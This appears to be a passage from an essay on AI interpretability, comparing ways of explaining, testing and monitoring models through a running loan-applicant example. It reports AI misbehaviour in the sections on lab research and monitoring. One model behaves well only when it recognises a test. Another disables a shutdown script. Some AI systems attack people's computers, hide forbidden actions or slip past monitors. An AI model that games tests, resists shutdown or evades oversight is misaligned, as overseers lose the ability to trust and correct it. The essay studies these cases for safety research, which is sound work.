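In principle, existing words might describe any machine concept, but the description could be very long. Hewitt and colleagues give the example of having to discuss houses without the word "house". A new word is also easy to combine with old ones, and using it reminds researchers that a pattern resembling "sentiment" may differ from what people mean by that word. A useful explanation of a network, like a good word, needs to leave out most detail but still be specific.

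They tested the idea on Gemma, a language model from Google. The method works like this:

1. Add a new word, w, to the model's vocabulary, with its own list of numbers, E_w.
2. Put the word into ordinary requests, and pair each request with a preferred reply and a rejected one.
3. Adjust E_w until the model favours the preferred replies. Leave every other weight alone, so that the model behaves exactly as before when nobody uses the word.

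With x for a request, the training minimises an average loss over all the examples:

`min over E_w of E[ loss(x, preferred reply, rejected reply) ]`

One new word meant roughly "make sure the reply has the length I ask for". Gemma never met the length limits in the test requests without it, and met them much more often with it. Another new word, a request for variety, made Gemma's guesses much more varied when it had to guess a secret number from 1 to 9. Without the word, Gemma mostly said 5 or 7 and had only about a 20% chance of being right within 100 guesses, while random guessing has a 69% chance within ten (`1 − (8/9)¹⁰ ≈ 0.69`).

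These two words taught human concepts to a machine, while a third was meant to give people a word for a machine's concept. The researchers had Gemma score its own replies, then trained a word for "good" on the highest- and lowest-scoring ones. When they used this word to ask for extremely "good" replies, Gemma scored them 3.8 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.2 for extremely "not good" replies. Gemma refused a request for an extremely "not good" tiramisu recipe on safety grounds, and the replies it scored lowest were often refusals.

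So people can direct a model with a coined word before they know exactly what it means. But the concept here was a variation on a familiar one, and the difference in scores was small. Training also gives the word whatever meaning lowers the loss. If Gemma's high-scoring replies also tended to be effusive, the word could partly mean "effusive", and users would have to learn this from examples, much as the grandmasters studied puzzles. A thought log could include such words, and Chalmers already allows for propositions that our language can't express, but Lucie would still need someone to teach her the words.

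### When a rough translation is enough

People may not need to understand most of a machine's concepts. A chess player can know that AlphaZero is trying to win without understanding its plan. Similarly, a safety team mainly needs to know a few things, such as whether a system is deceiving its operators or trying to avoid shutdown. Koepke and colleagues found that quite different models share broad categories, which gives some hope that a rough translation into human concepts can capture these distinctions.

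When a decision depends on a difference within one category, a rough translation hides that difference. Suppose Lucie's lender uses a model that relies on a blend of features people translate as "unstable income". The label covers two patterns inside the model, and the lender refuses 90 of the 100 applicants with one pattern and 10 of the 100 with the other. "Unstable income" describes both groups fairly, but it doesn't explain why Lucie was in the group the lender mostly refused.

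The bank could discover this without naming either pattern, by checking whether applicants with the same label get different decisions and then swapping the patterns inside the model. It could also stop the lender from using the difference. But it couldn't give Lucie a reason until someone worked out what the patterns stood for, which might be her postcode.

Small mismatches also become more dangerous when a system searches hard for ways to reach a goal. Suppose the lender also writes to customers, and its concept of "misleading" matches ours in almost every ordinary letter. If it tries thousands of wordings to find the one that sells the most loans, it may well choose a letter that we would call misleading but it wouldn't. This is why Wentworth wants a translation that is robust as well as faithful. Tests on ordinary letters wouldn't reveal the problem, because the two concepts almost always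 agree there.

The hardest cases are dangers that people have no category for. If the ants in Conitzer's second memoir could have read the humans' minds, they might have found the goal of killing anteaters. A correct translation of that goal would have reassured them, because they had no words to describe the farms.

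## Whether safety can do without such explanations

If people can't translate everything a capable system represents, it matters whether safety requires it. We already rely on many things that nobody can explain, and some philosophers and AI researchers think we could rely on AI systems in the same way.

### Treatments that work for unknown reasons

In 2019, the philosopher Alex John London defended this view with examples from medicine. Doctors trusted aspirin and lithium because patients got better. They prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked, and they have used lithium to stabilise moods for about half a century, though the reason it works is still uncertain.

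London thinks people expect experts to explain themselves because they are thinking of fields like structural engineering. Engineers know most of what determines whether a bridge will stand, so they can explain a design and predict how it will behave. Medical researchers know far less about the body. They usually have a theory about why each drug should work, but about nine in ten drugs that enter development never win approval, and half of those that reach the last stage of trials fail.

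Trusting a plausible explanation has also harmed patients. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy to smaller operations for breast cancer because they thought removing as much tissue as possible would stop the cancer from returning. Clinical trials eventually showed this theory was false. In a trial of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A, people who took the supplements had more cancer and more deaths than the control group, and researchers stopped the trial early.

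London therefore calls a blanket preference for simpler models a "lethal prejudice" when it makes diagnosis or treatment less accurate and brings patients no other benefit. He wants regulators to treat an AI system much like a drug. They would approve it only for particular tasks on which it had tested as accurate, require trials against current practice, and keep auditing it after release.

London also reads the example of asthma and pneumonia differently from Zerilli. The system correctly predicts that these patients have a low risk of death under current care. It becomes dangerous only if a hospital uses it to decide who needs intensive care. On this view, the hospital mainly has to know which question it can answer with its data. But researchers noticed the problem because a more readable model, trained on the same data, contained the pattern as an explicit rule.

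Maya Krishnan's *Against Interpretability* (2020) argues more generally that the idea of interpretability is unclear, and that people usually want it for some other purpose, such as finding out whether a decision was justified, preventing discrimination, or settling what to do when an algorithm and a person disagree. In Krishnan's view, there are other ways to achieve each of these. For example, if Lucie's bank is worried about discrimination, it can compare refusals across groups and examine the data the system learned from.

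This is a good reason to ask what an explanation is for before demanding one. It applies less well to hidden goals, because a system's goals are themselves part of its inner workings. Krishnan wrote mainly about systems that classify cases, where hidden goals are hardly a concern. Debates about medical AI have led to a similar distinction. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, a review of arguments on both sides, finds a compelling case against black boxes that act autonomously, but not against all medical AI that lacks an explanation.

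### A drug can't tell that it is in a trial

London's comparison assumes that a treatment does the same thing in a trial as it does afterwards, which is a safe assumption for aspirin. People react to being tested, so researchers often keep patients and doctors from knowing who is getting the real drug. But the drug itself can't detect a trial and act differently, as an AI system might.

Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, which Nanda and colleagues posted in December 2025, describes a case where developers had to do the equivalent. When Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release, the rate of misaligned behaviour fell unexpectedly to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests, and it behaved well to pass them. Researchers compared Claude's activations on two contrasting prompts to find a pattern that represents being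 tested, called a steering vector. They subtracted this pattern from Claude's activations to partly suppress its awareness of being tested, and the rate rose to about 8%.

A bigger trial would not have revealed this, because more tests like it would only have shown how Claude behaves when it recognises a test. The 8% may not be the true rate either, because subtracting a pattern can have side effects. Nanda and colleagues say that a core difficulty in such work is showing that the behaviour depended on awareness of the test.

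The case doesn't fully support either side. Outside testing failed, and a tool that worked on the model's activations helped to fix it. But the researchers needed to recognise only one concept, "this is a test", and had little idea what the rest of the model was doing. They might also have solved the problem without looking inside the model, by writing more realistic tests, although Nanda and colleagues expect this to be very difficult in the long run.

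London's proposal also relies on a short list of approved uses. That suits a system that scores loan applications but not an agent whose work ranges from writing software to negotiating with suppliers, because nobody can run a trial for each task it might take on. Doctors can also stop prescribing a drug once the first patients react badly, whereas an agent with access to a bank's records could do all its damage at once.

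### Trusting a proof without understanding the prover

Mathematics offers a much clearer example of trust without understanding. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson recounts in *The Mathocalypse* that OpenAI released an AI-generated proof of the Unique Games Conjecture in October 2026. A unique game is a puzzle in which each rule links two variables, and the value of one determines the value of the other. The conjecture is that it can be extremely hard to tell a puzzle in which nearly all the rules can hold together from one in which hardly any can. It implies that for many practical problems, such as how best to divide a network, computers can't do even slightly better than the standard approximations without solving a whole class of problems for which nobody knows a fast method.

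OpenAI also released a version of the proof for Lean, a program that checks proofs. Someone writes the theorem in Lean's formal language, along with a proof broken into small steps. A small core program then checks whether each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules, and rejects the proof if any step fails. Anyone can run this check without knowing how the model found the proof, or what its beliefs or goals were during the search.

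The check would work even if the model were trying to deceive people. A dishonest drug company could bias a trial, and a model that recognises a test can behave well until the test is over, but a false step in a proof is false no matter who wrote it. Lean's result can mislead people only if the checker has a fault or the formal statement doesn't mean what readers think it means. People therefore still have to understand the theorem, but not the model that proved it.

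This refutes the broadest version of the claim that human-compatible AI must be legible, since people can safely rely on at least one kind of output from a system they can't read. But the guarantee covers only the theorem. It doesn't show that the model behaved well while looking for the proof, for instance if it had internet access.

Developers can extend the same approach to software. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team*, language models are making formal verification, which means proving that a program meets an exact specification, feasible at a much larger scale. Lucie's bank could ask for a proof about its lender's decisions, D:

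`for all applications a and b that differ only in the postcode field: D(a) = D(b)`

The lender could satisfy this formula and still treat people from her postcode worse. If her bank statements mention a local supermarket, the lender might infer her neighbourhood from that, and both applications in the formula would mention the same supermarket. The bank wants a lender that doesn't penalise people for where they live, but nobody has written that down precisely enough to check.

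A program cannot fully check most of what agents do. If an agent writes to Lucie about refinancing her loan, whether the letter is misleading depends on what she already knows and how she will understand it, and no program has a definition of "misleading" to check the letter against. If the agent clears out old files, a checker can confirm which ones it deleted but not whether somebody will need them next year. A mathematician can check a proof before relying on it, but the consequences of an action often appear only after it is too late to undo.

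### Weather forecasts without molecules

The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks makes another version of the objection. He accepts that researchers should study what happens inside AI systems, but argues in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), an essay for the website AI Frontiers, that many have been studying it at the wrong level. The essay is about mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to explain a model's behaviour by working out which neurons and circuits produce it.

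Hendrycks compares large models to the weather, which meteorologists study without tracking individual molecules because useful patterns appear only at a larger scale. Psychologists likewise don't explain a person's behaviour by adding up the contribution of each neuron. Hendrycks also notes that an advanced model's weights take up terabytes and a paragraph takes up less than a kilobyte, so a paragraph that explained the whole model would have to be about a billion times shorter than the model. If such a summary existed, Hendrycks thinks developers could probably have built a much simpler model.

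A shorter explanation also has to leave things out, and Hendrycks expects it to omit the rare cases where simple rules give no clear answer. Those cases are often the ones that matter for safety. This is a serious problem when summarizing an entire model, but less of one when investigating a single decision, because most of those terabytes have nothing to do with why the lender refused Lucie.

The essay then goes through a decade of disappointing results:

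- Saliency maps highlight the parts of an image that supposedly mattered to a model's decision. Researchers found in 2020 that some of these maps barely changed when they replaced layers of the model with random numbers, so the maps could hardly be showing what it had learned.
- In 2021, researchers found a clear pattern in the sentences that most strongly activated one neuron in the language model BERT. With a different collection of sentences, the pattern disappeared and the neuron seemed to respond to something else.
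- In 2023, a DeepMind team spent months finding the parts of a 70-billion-weight model, Chinchilla, that handled one specific task. A slight change to the format of the task made the explanation less accurate.
- Sparse autoencoders did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in what users wrote.

Hendrycks concludes that the returns have been "roughly nonexistent" and that research funding should shrink accordingly. Cammarata draws a different lesson from part of this history. Researchers lost confidence in single neurons partly because of InceptionV1, an early image model in which one neuron responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer made sense. Cammarata blames weak tools and flaws in that network's design. Ordinary improvements to the design, with no change in size or training data, made 99–100% of the neurons in the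 same layer easy to interpret. This result weakens the argument from failed methods but not the argument from scale, since a person who understood every neuron would still have to explain what billions of connections do together.

These arguments are compatible with high-level descriptions. Hendrycks recommends representation engineering, which looks for patterns across many neurons that correspond to a property such as honesty, then strengthens or weakens them. The steering vector for being tested is the same kind of tool. Hendrycks doubts that people could ever write out all of a model's reasoning step by step, which counts against a complete version of Chalmers's thought log. But Hendrycks still wants developers to measure honesty, a human concept, inside the model and train for it directly.

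Rare cases may be a problem for this approach too. A pattern that separates honest from dishonest answers in ordinary conversations may fail in an unusual one, and researchers who don't know the mechanism behind the pattern will find it harder to predict when it will fail.

### Two laboratories change course

In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda's team explained why it gave up the goal of completely reverse-engineering neural networks. The team had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, measuring progress mainly by how accurately the autoencoders could reconstruct activations from a small number of features. That accuracy turned out to reveal little about whether the features were useful. The reconstruction error never disappeared, and nobody could say how small it had to be.

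The team also tried the features on practical tasks. It expected a classifier built from a few readable features to handle unfamiliar data better than an ordinary classifier, but it generally did not. The features also worked poorly when researchers used them to make a model forget things. In the work on Sonnet 4.5, they did no better than the steering vector, which came from a single pair of prompts. They were useful mainly for discovering things nobody had thought to look for, such as a model's internal signal for whether it has learned any facts about a person.

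In another investigation, the Google DeepMind team didn't need to look inside the model. Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving maths problems in a computer terminal when it learned that the machine would shut down before it could finish. The model sometimes disabled the shutdown script, which looked like an attempt to preserve itself. The researchers read its chain of thought and found that it seemed confused about whether to finish the problems or allow the shutdown. When they added to the prompt that shutdown took absolute precedence, the model always complied.

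That result supports the weak reading of the claim. The researchers attributed Gemini's behaviour to its goal and its confusion about the instructions, and confirmed this explanation by changing the prompt. They could do this because the chain of thought was informative, but chains of thought in newer models are becoming less informative.

The team still regards full reverse-engineering as one reasonable bet among several, but it now recommends starting with the simplest method and judging every method by whether it helps with a safety-related task. A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* objected that this would steer people away from deep discoveries, since neither Newton nor Darwin could have said in advance what their theories would be good for. Another replied that the vast majority of progress comes from small improvements, and pointed out that not everyone thinks researchers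 must understand intelligence deeply before they can substantially reduce the risks from AI.

Anthropic's interpretability team reached a similar position a year later. Lindsey reports that a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, while translating activations into text is proving tractable. Anthropic now uses such translations to monitor models in use, although the team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

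One reason for the change was that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Another was a series of incidents in which Claude and other AI systems attacked real people's computer systems or tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. Lindsey writes that investigations of such incidents often depend on what the model was "thinking" when it acted. The public and most engineers could not work that out from a list of the neurons involved.

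Both laboratories therefore kept the part of interpretability that describes models in human terms and put less effort into the part that works upwards from neurons. These choices show what two experienced teams currently find useful, but they don't show that a complete account is impossible. Both teams were choosing between research projects, not deciding whether safety requires explanations.

### Preventing harm

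AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well people can tell what a system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence. The definition does not limit what counts as evidence. To prevent harm, people can test a system from outside, run simple detectors on its activations, or read descriptions of its beliefs and goals.

Outside testing is best at measuring how often a system fails in situations like those in the test. It also shows what a system does, but the system may be able to do more. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examined models that other researchers had trained to forget hazardous cybersecurity knowledge. These models did badly on questions about the subject, as their developers intended. But when Shone and Dunlap studied the models' neurons, they found that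 most of the training methods appeared to have hidden the knowledge rather than removed it. A company that relied on the test scores could release a model from which an attacker might recover the knowledge.

A simple detector, such as a probe that scores activations for harmful content, takes so little compute that it can run on everything a model does, and it doesn't have to be understandable to people. Shone and Dunlap tested single neurons with understandable meanings as detectors. These generally found harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually not as well as classifiers trained on labelled examples. For a known danger with many examples, the best detector may therefore be one whose workings nobody can describe.

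Alarms have a problem with rare events, however. Suppose that one in 10,000 of an agent's actions is harmful, and that a detector catches 99% of harmful actions and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. Out of a million actions, 100 are harmful and the detector catches 99 of them. It also flags 1% of the other 999,900, or 9,999 actions. Only about one alarm in a hundred is real, and the score gives no hint about which one:

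`99 / (99 + 9,999) ≈ 1%`

A description in words can help people sort the alarms, because "the model thinks this file is a backup" and "the model is hiding its mistake" call for different responses. It can also reveal a problem that no detector was built for, as when Fraser-Taliente and colleagues traced Claude's unexpected Russian answers to faulty training data. But false details in the descriptions may lead people to dismiss a real alarm. A detector and a translator that read the same activations may also miss the same things, so using both is less of a safeguard than it seems.

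None of these methods is good at proving that a system is safe. *Whatever the Odds* (Henry, 2026) quotes Nanda's view that interpretability is a promising way to demonstrate misalignment, "but failure to do so tells us little." According to the interviewer Wiblin, Nanda no longer sees a path to understanding deeply and reliably what AI systems are thinking. If that is right, people who insist on such understanding before they trust a powerful system will have to do without the system or find a safeguard that doesn't depend on trust. For example, they could limit the system's access or require a person to approve anything irreversible. In OpenAI's tests, Astra almost never got past a sensitive monitor that saw both its actions and its chain of thought, which is encouraging. But deliberately poor work is harder to detect by monitoring actions, and the person giving approval has to understand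 what they are approving.

### Justifying decisions and working together

A successful trial would justify the bank's use of its lender, but it wouldn't explain why Lucie was refused. Even if the lender is right about 98% of applicants, she may be among the other 2%. Testing the lender from the outside can still help her. If the bank reruns her application with a different postcode and the lender approves it, she has grounds to challenge the refusal.

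A detector is of little use to her because it might show that the lender's activations contain information about her postcode, but not that this information affected the decision. A faithful description of the lender's reasons would come closest to what she wants. She can't check whether a description is faithful, so the bank would have to support it with the same kind of test.

People who work with an AI system also need to know when to rely on it. A trial measures the accuracy of the system alone, but patients' outcomes depend on what a doctor does with its advice. A doctor who ignores a correct warning or follows a wrong one loses some of the accuracy that London wants to protect. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* argues that even approximate explanations can improve users' practical understanding of a black box, make teams of clinicians and AI more accurate, and help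 clinicians justify their decisions.

A system's track record can partly replace an explanation. A radiologist who has seen a system fail on blurred scans will learn to double-check those, even without knowing why it fails. An explanation is more useful when a case is new to both the radiologist and the system. If the system flags a possible fracture and gives a dark line near the wrist as the reason, the radiologist can look at the line and recognise it as a fold in the patient's sleeve. A score of 87% alone wouldn't show the radiologist what to check. But the explanation has to identify what the system actually responded to. Otherwise, the radiologist may dismiss a real fracture because of a harmless line that had no effect on the system's answer.
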